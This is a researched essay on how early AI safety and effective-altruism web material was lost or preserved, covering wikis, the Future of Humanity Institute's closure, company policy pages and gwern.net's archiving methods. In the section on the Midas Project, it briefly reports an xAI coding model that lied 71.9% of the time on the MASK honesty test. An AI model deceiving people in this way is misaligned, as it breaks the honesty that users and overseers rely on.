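**The EA Wiki.** The effective altruism movement's first wiki was on Wikia, an ad-supported wiki host. In the mid-2010s, volunteers moved it to EA Hub, a site for members of the movement, to remove the advertisements and gain more control. They wanted people to sign in with their existing accounts from other effective altruism sites, but outdated extensions made this difficult, so they settled for Google accounts.

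The volunteers also added support for embedding documents from outside services such as Hackpad, which closed in 2017. A copy of the wiki's own pages would not have included the text of those documents. The wiki later had an address at wiki.eahub.org, and a reader who found a broken link asked whether the wiki still existed. Nobody seems to have announced when it closed. The EA Forum had its own wiki by 2021, but it is unclear how much of the earlier wiki went into it.

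MIRI opened the **Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum** in 2015 for technical work on the theory behind safe AI, such as how an idealised agent should reason and make decisions. The Alignment Forum replaced it in 2018 and took in its posts. Much of the material was mathematical and had few readers outside the field, so the general public would have been unlikely to rescue it.

In 2020 LessWrong began letting authors embed forecasting questions in their posts, using a service run by Ought, a nonprofit research organisation. Readers could enter a probability and see what others had predicted. When Ought shut down the connection between its service and other sites, the LessWrong team imported all the existing questions and predictions and made them read-only. This did little harm to the record, because a forecast made before an outcome is more useful afterwards if nobody can change it. Authors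 could not add new questions until the team rebuilt the feature for Arbital's claims in 2025.

### Why some of these sites survived

The LessWrong and EA wikis both ran on MediaWiki, a widely used program with standard export tools, so the software can't be why LessWrong's wiki had an orderly import and the EA Wiki faded away. LessWrong had paid staff who wanted the old pages for the tag system they were building. The EA Wiki's volunteers had a to-do list but no comparable team to receive the content.

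Arbital's pages, by contrast, survived even though its unusual software made them difficult to move. Yudkowsky's reputation probably helped, since most of the articles the LessWrong team recommends are his. But the import also included other contributors' mathematics pages, much as Archive Team's copy of Google+ included unknown users.

The transfers also depended on timing, because LessWrong's programmers could still get the data when they moved Arbital, the old wiki and Ought's predictions. Arbital's data might not have lasted. If the server had failed permanently in 2023, readers would have had the 2019 copies but no public pages written since, and perhaps no way to restore the features. The volunteers had made those copies without help from the site's operators, so they could act years before anyone arranged an official transfer.

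All four collections that were moved to a new site are now on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, which share a database, so their future depends largely on one team. Andreev regretted not having pushed to move the Agent Foundations forum to Arbital, where it would have given him a ready supply of users. Arbital would have been a worse home for the forum's posts, because nobody could log in to it by 2025 and the posts would have needed rescuing with the rest of the site.

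## Organisations that closed, changed name or rewrote their pages

An organisation can replace its whole website in an afternoon, whereas Arbital decayed over years. The people who wrote the pages may have no say in what happens to the old addresses.

### An institute and a fund that closed

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 to study big questions about humanity's future, including the risks of advanced AI. A landing page and a four-paragraph statement replaced its website on 16 April 2024, as Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

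The Future of Humanity Institute's (FHI) old site was at fhi.ox.ac.uk, part of the University of Oxford's domain, so the university decides what readers find there. FHI's closing statement and a guide to its work are now at futureofhumanityinstitute.org. The EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* entry gives both addresses and notes that there doesn't seem to be much left at the old one.

On its new site, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) attributes its closure to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. In the Oxford Times, a university spokesperson said only that Oxford regularly reviews how it organises research and had decided to close the institute. Anders Sandberg, a longtime FHI researcher, thought that FHI "did not fit in with the surrounding administrative culture",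 in remarks that a reader copied into the LessWrong thread *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down*. The staff probably had several months to prepare, longer than Typepad's customers had.

The new site lists seven books and about 60 papers by subject. It also links to a collection of technical reports and to the Internet Archive's snapshots of the old site. Journal papers were never at much risk, but technical reports are at more. For example, many later works cite Allan Dafoe's *AI governance: a research agenda* (2018) by its address on the old site. The new site lists the agenda, but a reader whose link fails has to know that the new site exists to find it there. Event notices, news items and other pages left off the new site probably survive only as snapshots.

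FHI's final report, Sandberg's oral history of the institute, is a PDF on a server belonging to the website host Squarespace. Its address is mostly a string of codes, one of which appears to be the upload time, on 13 April 2024, three days before the closure. The address is fragile because, as with a typepad.com address, only the hosting company can redirect it. A citation that gives the report's title and the new site's home page will probably last longer.

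The FTX Future Fund closed with no such preparation. It launched in late February 2022 to fund ambitious projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. It belonged to the FTX Foundation, which shut down that November when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, according to the EA Forum. By mid-December, every page on ftxfuturefund.org returned a 404 error.

A copy of the fund's site was still online at an address belonging to a web design company, which had presumably built the site. The copy looked complete, but its grants page dated from June 2022, and the fund had updated the official page in September with a higher total. The date was the only sign that the copy's page was old, and anyone who took figures from it would have understated the fund's spending.

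The Internet Archive has better evidence, including snapshots of the grants page from 1 November 2022 and the "regrants" page from 24 October. Regrants were awards the fund made on the recommendation of outside people it had chosen. The two lists may not include every grant the fund announced.

One reader downloaded nearly all of the design company's copy and offered it on request, along with a checksum, a code computed from the file's contents. Anyone who receives the file can use the checksum to confirm that it hasn't changed since the code was computed. The checksum can't show whether the file matches the official site, and in this case the file would not have matched.

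### New names and new domains

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 and launched a new website the same day. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives several reasons for the change. Outsiders confused Open Philanthropy with better-known organisations, and thought of it as the staff of a single foundation, Good Ventures, although it increasingly worked with other donors. "Open" also referred partly to an unusual degree of transparency that the staff had found hard to keep up as the organisation grew. In the early years they published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, and the 2014 notes on MIRI's strategy come from that period.

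The new structure may matter more than the new name to anyone tracing who paid for early AI safety work. The old site had one central database of grants. On the new site, each fund has its own set of "featured grants", so a reader who wants to see everything the organisation funded in a given year may find only a selection. The post doesn't mention redirects or explain whether the full database is still available. The new home page has a picture with one dot for every grant from July 2012 to July 2025, so the data existed in usable form at the time of the move.

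When an organisation changes its name, others have to decide whether to update their pages that mention it. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that helped to start Open Philanthropy, updated its page on the relationship between the two organisations (GiveWell, 2017). The page dates from September 2017, but its title now uses Open Philanthropy's later name, Coefficient Giving. GiveWell shows both the original date and the date of the last update, December 2025, so a careful reader can at least tell that the page has changed.

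MIRI also dropped the name Singularity Institute in 2013 and moved from singinst.org to intelligence.org. One of the papers that moved was Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposes that an advanced AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Older citations link to singinst.org/upload/CEV.html and newer ones to intelligence.org/files/CEV.pdf. Because the folder and file format also changed, a redirect that only swapped the domain would lead to a missing page, so the paper needs its own redirect on the old domain.

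METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was called ARC Evals until late 2023. Its old address, evals.alignment.org, still works and leads to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list that must be newer than the name change because it mentions a summit in May 2024. But METR's former parent, the Alignment Research Center, owns the domain, so METR can't guarantee that the address will last.

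The US government's centre for testing AI has had three names in about three years. It began as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A statement listed under the Commerce Department's *AI Safety Institute* tag describes CAISI as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

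NIST seems to have left the older announcements unchanged. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, about agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, still used the original name in June 2026. Unlike GiveWell's approach, this preserves what the institute told the public at the time, but anyone looking for all of the centre's work has to search for three names. The latest documents on NIST's news list also replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI", as in a draft guide to evaluating "SI-Driven Uplift", so a search for "AI" may miss them.

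### The commitments that Anthropic removed and restored

In July 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and others agreed to voluntary safety commitments that the Biden administration had proposed. The commitments included testing AI systems before release and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. Anthropic listed its commitments on a page called "Tracking Voluntary Commitments", which it later renamed "Transparency Hub".

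In early March 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that commitments from 2023 had disappeared from a page on Anthropic's website. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports that the missing text included promises to share information about managing AI risks and to do research on bias and discrimination. Separate commitments on sexual images remained.

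The edit looked suspicious because it came a few weeks after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on X that the edit "isn't a change in substance", that the company still followed the commitments and that it was working on a fix. Readers at the time could not check his claims from the page itself.

Later evidence mostly supports Clark. Anthropic's archived copy of the page from 28 August 2025 lists eight sets of voluntary commitments, with the 2023 White House commitments fourth. The White House commitments don't seem to appear anywhere else in the document. Nearly every part ends with a note naming the commitments it relates to, but these notes cite international agreements from Japan's G7 presidency and the Seoul summit instead. Anthropic explains at the top that the frameworks overlap considerably, which may fully explain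 the omission. The copy shows that Anthropic restored the commitments to its list, but readers can't easily tell which practices it regards as fulfilling them.

Anthropic now offers archived copies of the page for each half-year since January 2025, an improvement that makes gradual changes easy to see. In August 2025, for example, the company described risk thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI systems that do AI research on their own. By July 2026, the thresholds in the same policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. Radiological and nuclear threats had moved to a separate document that Anthropic wrote to comply with California law. Readers following a 2025 citation for the nuclear threshold would now find a page that puts nuclear threats under a different policy.

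One copy per half-year would not have settled the dispute of March 2025, though. The page had at least three versions between January and August of that year (with the commitments, without them and with them again), and a single copy can show only one. The description under the archive's copy for January to June 2026 also gives the dates of the previous half-year by mistake, so a hurried reader could cite the wrong version.

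### A government announcement that lasted less than a week

On 5 May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would let government scientists test new AI models for security flaws before release. By the following Monday the announcement was gone. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the link first opened a page reading "Sorry, we cannot find that page". It later redirected to the website of CAISI, the centre responsible for the tests, so a link checker would probably have counted it as working again.

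Nobody has publicly explained the removal. According to the version of the story that ARY News ran under the same headline, neither the Commerce Department nor the White House had responded to questions. The department may have withdrawn the announcement because of its contents, or somebody may have published it too early or in the wrong place. The text survives in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which may be the deleted page or a separate copy. Reuters had also reported the main points, so the public would have known about the agreements anyway.

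The same centre has since stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). This is harder to repair than a deleted page, because archives can only recover material that was once online.

Government data can also change while the page around it stays the same. *An Automated Data Monitoring Toolkit and the AI Benchmarking Exercise* (2026), from Harvard's Public Data Project, describes a partial solution. Since October 2025, the project has been working with the group dataindex.us to build software that lets people choose a federal dataset and track changes inside it. The project leaves the choice to users because a table that looks obscure to one person may be essential to another, but a dataset that nobody chooses will go unmonitored.

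### Groups that watch for changes

Most automatic trackers request a page on a schedule, extract the text and compare it with the last saved version. If the two differ, the tracker keeps both and marks the passages that changed. A person then has to judge whether the change matters, because the tracker can't distinguish a corrected typo from a withdrawn promise.

Open Terms Archive, a project that records the terms and policies of online services, checks each document twice a day, twelve hours apart. Its *GenAI EU* collection has followed 56 documents from 12 providers of generative AI since 11 November 2025. The project would almost certainly have recorded an edit like Anthropic's if the page had been on its list, but it could miss an edit that a company reversed within a few hours.

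If a company moves its policy to a new address, the tracker also cannot find the text until somebody updates the address. This evidently happens, since the project asks volunteers to "restore failing terms".

Projects that track these changes can also close. Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib* collection began in September 2023 as a project of the law clinic at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, to study how AI companies responded to draft laws. Volunteers took it over when the research ended. It covered 141 documents from 48 services in the European Union and China before it stopped on 1 December 2025. The newer collection overlapped with it by only three weeks and covers a quarter as many services, none of them listed under China. There may be no comparable record of changes since December 2025 for the services that were dropped.

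Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (ASML, 2026) has built a similar service, also called Transparency Hub. It downloads companies' policy documents when they change, uses AI to check that each copy is accurate, and lets readers compare versions over time or between companies. The AI check could prevent false alarms about deleted documents by catching a common problem in automatic copying, where the program saves a login page or an error notice instead of the policy.

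The Midas Project also looks for cases where a company's behaviour departs from a policy that hasn't changed, and publishes its findings on a dashboard called Watchtower. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote for the group, describes several of these cases. In August 2025 xAI published a safety framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model made for coding.

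Google's case depended on how to interpret its framework's requirement for new safety evaluations after a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 the company released an updated reasoning mode that scored 84.6% on a benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the older model still applied, and later added that Google had done further evaluations. A program that only compared versions of the framework would have found nothing in either case, because neither company had edited the text. A saved copy is still useful because a reader needs the exact wording in force on the day of release to judge who was right.

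The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, and its readings of the policies are often open to dispute. Its reports are most useful to historians when they quote the old and new wording, which anyone can check, as well as giving the group's verdict.

### Dated versions and permanent names

A company can weaken a policy without damaging the record if the old version stays available. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which pledged to pause development if the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place. A third version, released in February 2026, dropped this pledge. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, said it had put the company under great pressure to declare its models less capable than the thresholds. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said in Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* that it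 made little sense to hold back alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Critics disliked the change, but they could describe it exactly because Anthropic had numbered the versions and explained the new one. Its Transparency Hub had also linked to the October 2024 policy as a separate file with the date in its name. The removal of the White House commitments was a much smaller change, but it caused more confusion because the page had no version number and no note of what had changed.

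Other files linked from the hub have 40-character codes for names. These look like checksums. If they are, any change to a file would give it a new address, so the old link could never show altered text. But as with Google's short links, readers can't tell anything about a document from its code.

| Practice | What a reader can recover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A "last updated" date | The fact that the page changed | The earlier wording is gone |
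| A copy every six months | The wording at one moment in each period | Brief changes leave no trace |
| A dated file for each version | The exact wording of every version | The organisation can delete the files |
| Deposit on arXiv | Every numbered version | Moderators accept only some kinds of document |
| A DOI | The document's current location | Somebody has to keep the location up to date |

arXiv assigns each paper a number and adds a version number whenever the authors revise it. The plain number opens the latest version, so an author who wants readers to see the text they discussed should cite the version as well. Earlier versions stay public even if the authors withdraw the paper. *The malicious use of artificial intelligence* (2018), which FHI researchers wrote with colleagues elsewhere, is on arXiv, and the closure of the institute's website did nothing to it.

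A DOI protects well against a change of domain but less well against a closure. If nobody is left to update the location, the DOI fails like any other link unless another archive holds the document and takes over. A DOI also doesn't prevent changes to the text, although some repositories issue a separate DOI for each version.

arXiv would not have accepted the Future Fund's grant list, which was neither a paper nor a report. Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, accepts spreadsheets and other research files and gives each version its own DOI. If the fund had deposited its list there in September 2022, the job would have taken a few minutes, and nobody would have had to compare a design company's leftover copy with snapshots three months later.

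## How individual authors archive the pages they link to

An author who cites a web page can save a copy while the page still works, even if they can't make its owner deposit it in a repository like Zenodo. The archiving system on gwern.net is unusually well documented. It is also directly relevant to AI research, because arXiv is one of the sites that gwern.net links to most.

### From checking links to saving pages

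Gwern began by sending other people's pages to public archives. *Writing a Wikipedia Link Archive Bot* (2008) describes a program that collected the external links in Wikipedia articles and submitted them to the Internet Archive and to WebCite, a service that has since largely stopped working. Gwern then adapted the code for a wiki, where it tried to archive every link on a page each time someone saved it, and later wrote a standalone program called archiver.

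archiver works through a text file of addresses and asks the archives to save each one. Every hour, another script added the pages that Gwern had just visited in Firefox. Between February 2014 and April 2017 the browser recorded 2,370,111 addresses, or about 2,055 a day. After Gwern filtered out junk and duplicates, 39,523 were left, about 34 a day. The filter was necessary because WebCite accepted only one address every 25 seconds or so, and an important page could disappear while it waited behind thousands of trivial ones.

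The program also downloaded a private copy of each page, because the public archives had often missed the page Gwern needed. After about six years these copies filled 55 GB. If a page went offline and no other copy existed, Gwern could convert the private copy into a PDF and publish it, as with Bradbury's paper on matrioshka brains.

A private copy is useful to readers only if the author knows that the original has gone. Gwern checked for dead links once a month with linkchecker, a program that follows every link on a site. It caught ordinary errors but not soft 404s, where a site serves some other page instead of returning an error. Gwern complained on LessWrong about learning from a reader that Carnegie Mellon University's repository of papers had broken all its PDF links and was sending visitors to the home page.

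Repairing broken links on gwern.net took more and more time. Around 2019, while looking for the new location of one linked page and waiting for the Wayback Machine to load, Gwern realised that saving the page in advance would have taken half a minute. In February 2020 the site switched to preemptive local archiving, saving and hosting a copy of each linked page while the original still works.

### How gwern.net saves a page

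Gwern writes the site as text files, and a program turns them into web pages. Each time the program runs, it checks every link against a database.

1. If the link is new, the program records the date and leaves the link as it is. It ignores addresses that match a list of exceptions, such as Wikipedia and YouTube.
2. Once 60 days have passed, the program sends the address to an archiving script. To spread out the work, it handles no more than twelve pages per run.
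3. The script opens the page in a browser and saves it with a tool called SingleFile. If the address leads to a PDF, the script downloads the file and makes its text searchable.
4. The script stores the copy in a folder named after the original site, under a file name that it calculates from the address.
5. The copy and the original open side by side, and Gwern checks that the copy is complete and readable.
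6. The next time the program runs, it puts the address of the copy into the link and stores the original address alongside it.

gildas's *SingleFile* is a free browser extension with about 84,000 users on Firefox. An ordinary "save page" command can leave out images that load only when the reader scrolls down, or keep fetching parts of the page from the original server. SingleFile loads those images first and then writes everything, including fonts and styling, into one HTML file. It has to convert the images into text to do this, which makes them about a third larger.

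The file name is a SHA-1 hash of the page's address, a 40-character code that a standard formula produces from any text. The same address always gives the same code, so the program can find a copy without searching. The script removes any anchor before it calculates the code, because links to two different parts of a page need only one copy. Because the code doesn't depend on the file's contents, it can't be used to check whether somebody has altered the file, unlike the checksum for the Future Fund's grant pages. For his older private copies, Gwern used a service that records proof of a file's date in Bitcoin's public ledger, which would at least expose later changes.

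Gwern Branwen's *linkArchive.sh* (2020) strips the code from the Substack posts it saves, because a saved post may appear for a moment before its own code reloads it as an error page. Many Substack authors use a custom domain, so the script can't identify these posts by domain and instead searches the page for signs of Substack's servers.

The script also tries to catch soft 404s by rejecting any file that is under one kilobyte or contains a phrase such as "404 Not Found" or "Access Denied". This test is crude and would also reject an article about link rot that quoted one of these phrases.

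Gwern's own check catches problems that the script can't, such as a sudden paywall or a missing picture. If a copy is bad, Gwern can make another by hand, find a different source or add the site to the list of exceptions. Gwern also deletes advertisements and menus, which makes the copy smaller and less likely to break, but readers have to trust that nothing important was deleted too.

For some sites, the script saves a different page from the one linked. A link to an arXiv paper normally leads to a page with the abstract, which would be of little use as a copy, so the script saves the PDF. If the link doesn't specify a version, the script saves whichever version is current that day. According to *LinkArchive.hs*, a guide to the site's code, the script also replaces LessWrong addresses with GreaterWrong ones before saving.

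### Why the site waits 60 days

A copy made on the day a page is published would miss readers' later comments and the author's corrections. When Gwern first suggested waiting before archiving a page, in a discussion on LessWrong, the proposed delay was about three months. Gwern guessed that this would capture 99% of the changes a page would ever have.

A page may disappear before the author archives it. Gwern originally waited 120 days, then 90, and cut the delay to 60 after repeatedly finding that a site had put up a paywall or shut down in the meantime. In the Pew sample, 8% of the newest pages were gone after about six months. At that rate, roughly 5.3% would disappear within 120 days and 2.7% within 60. Pages that an author has chosen to cite probably last longer than a random sample, which would make both figures too high.

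Because of the delay, the copy may also differ from what Gwern read. A copy made two months later might not meet the strict standard of Klein and colleagues. This matters little for a settled research paper, but more for a blog post that its author rewrote after criticism. A public archive may hold an earlier version, particularly if archiver submitted the page when Gwern first visited it.

### What the copies cost

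Soon after the switch, Gwern had copies for about 5,300 links, which took up 20 GB. By 9 March 2023, the collection had grown by about eight links a day to 14,352 links and 47 GB, or about 3.3 MB per link. Gwern doesn't seem to have published a newer total, but at that pace, it would have reached roughly 25,000 links and 80 GB by the end of 2026.

Storing this much data is cheap, but Gwern worried at first about the cost of sending it to readers from a cloud service. The site now runs on a dedicated server, which *Design Of This Website* attributes to the price of cloud bandwidth.

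The larger burden on Gwern is time. Checking a page takes between 10 and 60 seconds, and Gwern checks about ten a day, which takes at most ten minutes. At the same speed, checking all 14,352 would have taken between 40 and 240 hours. An author with a few hundred links could check them all in an afternoon.

### Is it less work than repairing dead links?

Gwern argues that archiving first is worthwhile as long as repairing a dead link takes more than two or three times as much work as saving a live one. Suppose that saving a page takes time a, that repairing a dead link takes k times as long, and that a share D of the links will die while the author still maintains the site. Saving every page costs a per link. Waiting and repairing the dead ones costs D × k × a per link on average. Archiving first is therefore less work when

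k > 1 / D

A threshold of two or three corresponds to losing between a third and a half of the links. The surveys described earlier give a range of values for D.

| Links or pages measured | Share lost | Archiving first is less work if a repair takes more than |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times links from 2018, after about 1 year | 6% | 17 times as long |
| Common Crawl pages from 2021, after about 2.5 years | 22% | 4.5 times as long |
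| Common Crawl pages from 2013, after about 10 years | 38% | 2.6 times as long |
| New York Times links from 2008, after about 11 years | 43% | 2.3 times as long |
| New York Times links from 1998, after about 21 years | 72% | 1.4 times as long |

Gwern's threshold is about right for a site that will last ten years or more, but too low for a blog that its author expects to abandon after two. At a constant loss of 4.5% a year, a third of the links would be gone after nine years and half after fifteen. At the 3% in Gwern's forecast for 2070, those losses would take 13 and 23 years.

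Repairing a link by hand probably takes far more than three times as long as saving a page. If tracing a missing page takes five minutes and checking a saved copy takes 30 seconds, k is 10. Archiving first would then save time overall once a tenth of the links had broken, which takes a little over two years at 4.5% a year.

Automatic repair weakens the argument for archiving links in advance. The Internet Archive lets programs look up the snapshot of a page closest to a given date. Gwern describes a short script that looks up the one closest to 1 January 1990, before the archive existed, to get the earliest snapshot, since later ones are more likely to show spam or a redesigned site. The script then replaces the dead address throughout the author's files. Repairing a whole batch might take minutes, so repairing a link could easily take less work than archiving it in advance (k < 1), in which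 case archiving first could never save work.

Gwern nevertheless treats this as a temporary patch, partly because the Internet Archive may have no copy or a bad one, and partly because relying on a single archive is risky. The formula also leaves out pages that nobody can recover, however hard they try. For those, a saved copy preserves text that would otherwise be lost. A saved copy also protects against content drift, which an author who only repairs dead links would miss.

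### Gwtar and very large pages

A SingleFile copy can be much bigger than the page looks, because it includes everything the page might need. An ordinary Medium blog post often exceeds 20 MB, and one research project's home page came to 485 MB, although its HTML was only 0.6 MB. A reader of the original site would download only the images that appeared on the screen, but a browser has to download the entire SingleFile copy.

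At first, gwern.net split large copies up again. *deconstruct_singlefile.php* (Achmiz, 2024) moves the images from a SingleFile copy into a folder, so that the browser can fetch each one when it needs it. Copies of more than 5 MB go through this process. But one page may then consist of dozens of files, which are harder to move, and anyone hosting the copy elsewhere has to keep them together.

In January 2026 Gwern wanted to republish a lecture by the game designer Brian Moriarty, whose website had gone offline. The page included audio recordings, and the SingleFile copy was 286 MB. *Gwtar* describes the new format that Gwern developed for such pages with Said Achmiz, who wrote much of the code for Gwern's site.

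A Gwtar file starts with a short script, followed by the page and all its images, sound and other parts in an ordinary archive. When a reader opens the file, the script stops the download before it reaches the archive, then requests only the section that contains the page's text. The image addresses in that text are deliberately wrong, so the browser's first attempt to load each image fails. The script detects the failure and requests the section of the file that contains the image. The reader sees a normal page. The server needs no special software because it already supports requests for part of a file, which browsers use to resume interrupted downloads.

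Gwtar also stores a checksum for each part and can include extra data for repairs. In a demonstration, Gwern damaged a file of about 5 MB at 32 random places. The damage affected 29 of the file's 1,997 blocks, and extra data equal to a quarter of the file was enough to restore it exactly. The extra data would not help if the whole file were lost.

Willison (2026) points out in *7 posts tagged "archiving"* that a Gwtar file doesn't work when opened directly from the reader's own computer, because browsers block its requests for security reasons. The reader first has to unpack it with a command that the file displays. Someone who finds the file in fifty years could still do this, since the archive inside is in a very common format, but a plain SingleFile copy would open without this step. At least one other tool, *sbot*, already uses Gwtar by default.

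### The argument over "(a)"

Before Gwern adopted local copies, LessWrong users debated the much simpler habit of following each link with an "(a)" linked to an archived copy. One commenter who did this in their own posts explained that present readers want the original, which may have changed in response to criticism, while future readers will probably find it broken and need the copy. The commenter had often wished for such links on the programmer Aaron Swartz's blog, where many of the original links no longer work.

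Gwern disliked adding a bracketed archive link after every ordinary link. Gwern argued that most people don't care whether a link leads to an original or an archive, as long as it works, and that the extra characters clutter the page while telling readers almost nothing, since anyone can look up an address in the Internet Archive. Gwern thought authors should replace a link if the original is dead, and link to an archived copy from the start if the site is unreliable, as Gwern considered Medium to be.

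Gwern allowed one exception. Academics can't edit a paper's PDF as its links die, and journals expect the original address, so the paper has to include both the original and archive links. The same reasoning would seem to apply to a blogger who never goes back to old posts. Alexander is said to write quickly and hardly ever reread his work, and "(a)" marks would have needed no maintenance on Slate Star Codex.

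Gwern suggested that authors could instead record when they first linked to a page and switch to a saved copy a few months later. The commenter agreed that this made sense but doubted it would spread, because even someone who cared about the problem probably wouldn't find time to learn how to build it. Adding an "(a)" takes 10 to 20 seconds per link, and the commenter expected most authors to find even that too much. Gwern answered that persuading authors one site at a time was hopeless anyway, and that only a browser plugin could reach many people.

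Both predictions have proved fairly accurate. Someone wrote a script to add the marks automatically, and the Brave browser began offering archived versions of missing pages, but neither "(a)" nor Gwern's method seems to have become common. Link rot also affected the thread itself. Gwern had linked to a longer explanation of the new system on Reddit, and a later reader reported that it was now accessible only through the Internet Archive.

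gwern.net has since moved some way towards serving both audiences. According to *LinkArchive.hs*, since April 2025 a script has changed each link back to the original address after the page loads. Most people who click therefore see the current version, while search engines and readers without JavaScript get the copy. The disadvantage is that if the original has died without Gwern noticing, a click can lead to the dead page even though a good copy exists.

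### Simpler tools

An author can use SingleFile without any of Gwern's other programs. *Finding and fixing dead links on this blog* describes a blogger who, inspired by Gwern, saves each cited page with SingleFile, uploads the file with the post and links to it. One advantage over linking to the Internet Archive is that readers can easily download the same file. The blogger also cleans up the copies, which reduced one newspaper article from 4.11 MB to 0.14 MB, and includes a link to the original to show where each copy came from.

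Other authors keep copies mainly for themselves. *Creating a local archive of all my bookmarks* describes how a programmer saves pages by hand and removes unneeded parts, without having to follow an institution's standards or provide public access. The archive preserves what one person found useful, but other readers benefit only if that person later publishes it.

ArchiveBox, free software that an author runs on their own computer or server, automates more of the work. The author gives it web addresses, bookmarks or a browser history, and it saves each page in several formats, which can include HTML, PDF, a screenshot and plain text, so if one method fails, another may still work. It stores the results as ordinary files in ordinary folders, which people can read without ArchiveBox. Its developers want the files to remain usable for 50 to 100 years.

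The extra formats take up space. ArchiveBox needs between 1 and 50 GB per thousand pages, depending largely on how much video and audio it saves, while Gwern's copies came to 3.3 GB per thousand. An author who uses ArchiveBox also has to add links to the copies. Gwern first considered using it for gwern.net, but explained in a note in the script only that it "didn't work out".

Some scripts save pages to the Internet Archive instead of to the author's own server. *rotgone* searches an author's files for links, saves any page that the archive lacks and replaces the link with the archived version. Saving takes about ten seconds per page. The script can also restore the original links if the author changes their mind or the archive is offline.

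In 2026 croissanthology published an archiver that Claude had written for the Mac terminal, and suggested that authors could ask Claude to do the job for them. This partly answers the objection on LessWrong that authors would never learn to build such a system, though they still have to keep it running and check what it saves. A commenter who archives favourite sites found that such programs worked less well in 2026 than in 2024, and had switched to a crawler that was better at getting past blocks.

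The same commenter warned from experience against automatically uploading every visited page to a public archive. Some sites protect a private page only by giving it an address that nobody is likely to guess, and submitting that address makes the page public. Gwern's old practice of submitting an entire browser history would carry the same risk, except for pages the filter removed.

A plugin for WordPress, which runs more than 40% of websites, may be the most practical option for people who don't use command-line tools. The Internet Archive's *Preserving the Open Web* (2026) reports that the Archive's engineers built the plugin with Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, and launched it in autumn 2025. The plugin finds the outside links in a blog's posts, checks whether the Wayback Machine has a copy of each page, and requests one if not. It can also submit the blog's own posts whenever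 the author updates them.

The plugin checks each link once a week. After three failures in a row, it sends readers to the archived copy, so a link that dies will usually stay broken for two or three weeks. It doesn't change the stored text of the post, and if the original page comes back, the link leads there again. The Internet Archive warns that the first round of checks can take many weeks on a blog with thousands of links.

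Requiring three failures prevents a brief outage from triggering a replacement, but it doesn't help with a site that always blocks the checker. One user complained in May 2026 that the plugin had marked amazon.com as missing, which could send readers to an old copy of a page that still worked. Another user found that excluding a link from the checks had no effect, but a later version fixed this.

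Michael Tsai used the plugin for several weeks and also found that it listed many working links as returning code 403 (*Internet Archive Wayback Machine Link Fixer*, 2025). Tsai was disappointed that the plugin repairs links in the reader's browser, which leaves the broken address in the page's HTML. But Tsai considered saving pages more important than repairing links, since an author can fix a broken link at any time but can't save a page that has already gone. By that standard, the plugin is useful even to a blogger who turns off the automatic replacements.

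### What personal copies can't keep

Hosting a copy of somebody else's page may infringe their copyright. Gwern has reported only one takedown request under US copyright law, from a local newspaper, despite hosting thousands of copies. This doesn't show that the copies are legal. Gwern asks search engines not to list them, partly because some owners might object, so some owners may not have complained because they don't know about the copies. ArchiveBox leaves legal questions to its users and advises those who publish their collections to provide contact details and a way to request removal.

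Pages that require a login are hard to archive for both technical and ethical reasons. Gwern's browser is supposed to use saved logins to get past the login page, but Gwern isn't sure that it does, and doesn't try to archive Facebook for gwern.net at all. ArchiveBox can import logins from a browser. But publishing a copy of a post that was meant only for friends would override the poster's choice.

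Archived copies of interactive pages lose the features that respond to the reader. SingleFile saves a page as it looked at one moment, so a copy of an Arbital guide would keep the explanation but not necessarily the questions that chose the next page for each reader. For this reason, gwern.net does not archive most video sites and online tools. Gwern thinks static text usually matters most, and this is true of nearly all the early writing on AI safety.

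The copies also depend on the person who keeps them. Gwern doesn't promise to maintain the automatic copies and doesn't want to set up redirects whenever their addresses change. The instructions that hide them from search engines also apply to other crawlers, so a public archive that follows those instructions won't save the copies. If gwern.net closed, most of them would probably disappear unless somebody had access to the server. Anyone who obtained the files could identify and sort them, because SingleFile records the original address and the date inside each one.

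Gwern lets search engines list a smaller number of copies, including Moriarty's lectures. *Gwtar* expresses the hope that other people will host these when gwern.net "inevitably dies". A single file makes that easier, but somebody still has to do it. In 2018 Willison asked on Twitter whether any company would accept one payment to host a file at a reliable address essentially forever. Nobody had a solution, and Willison concluded that the technology was less of an obstacle than creating an organisation, perhaps a foundation or a trust, that could keep such a promise.

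## The Wayback Machine and other public archives

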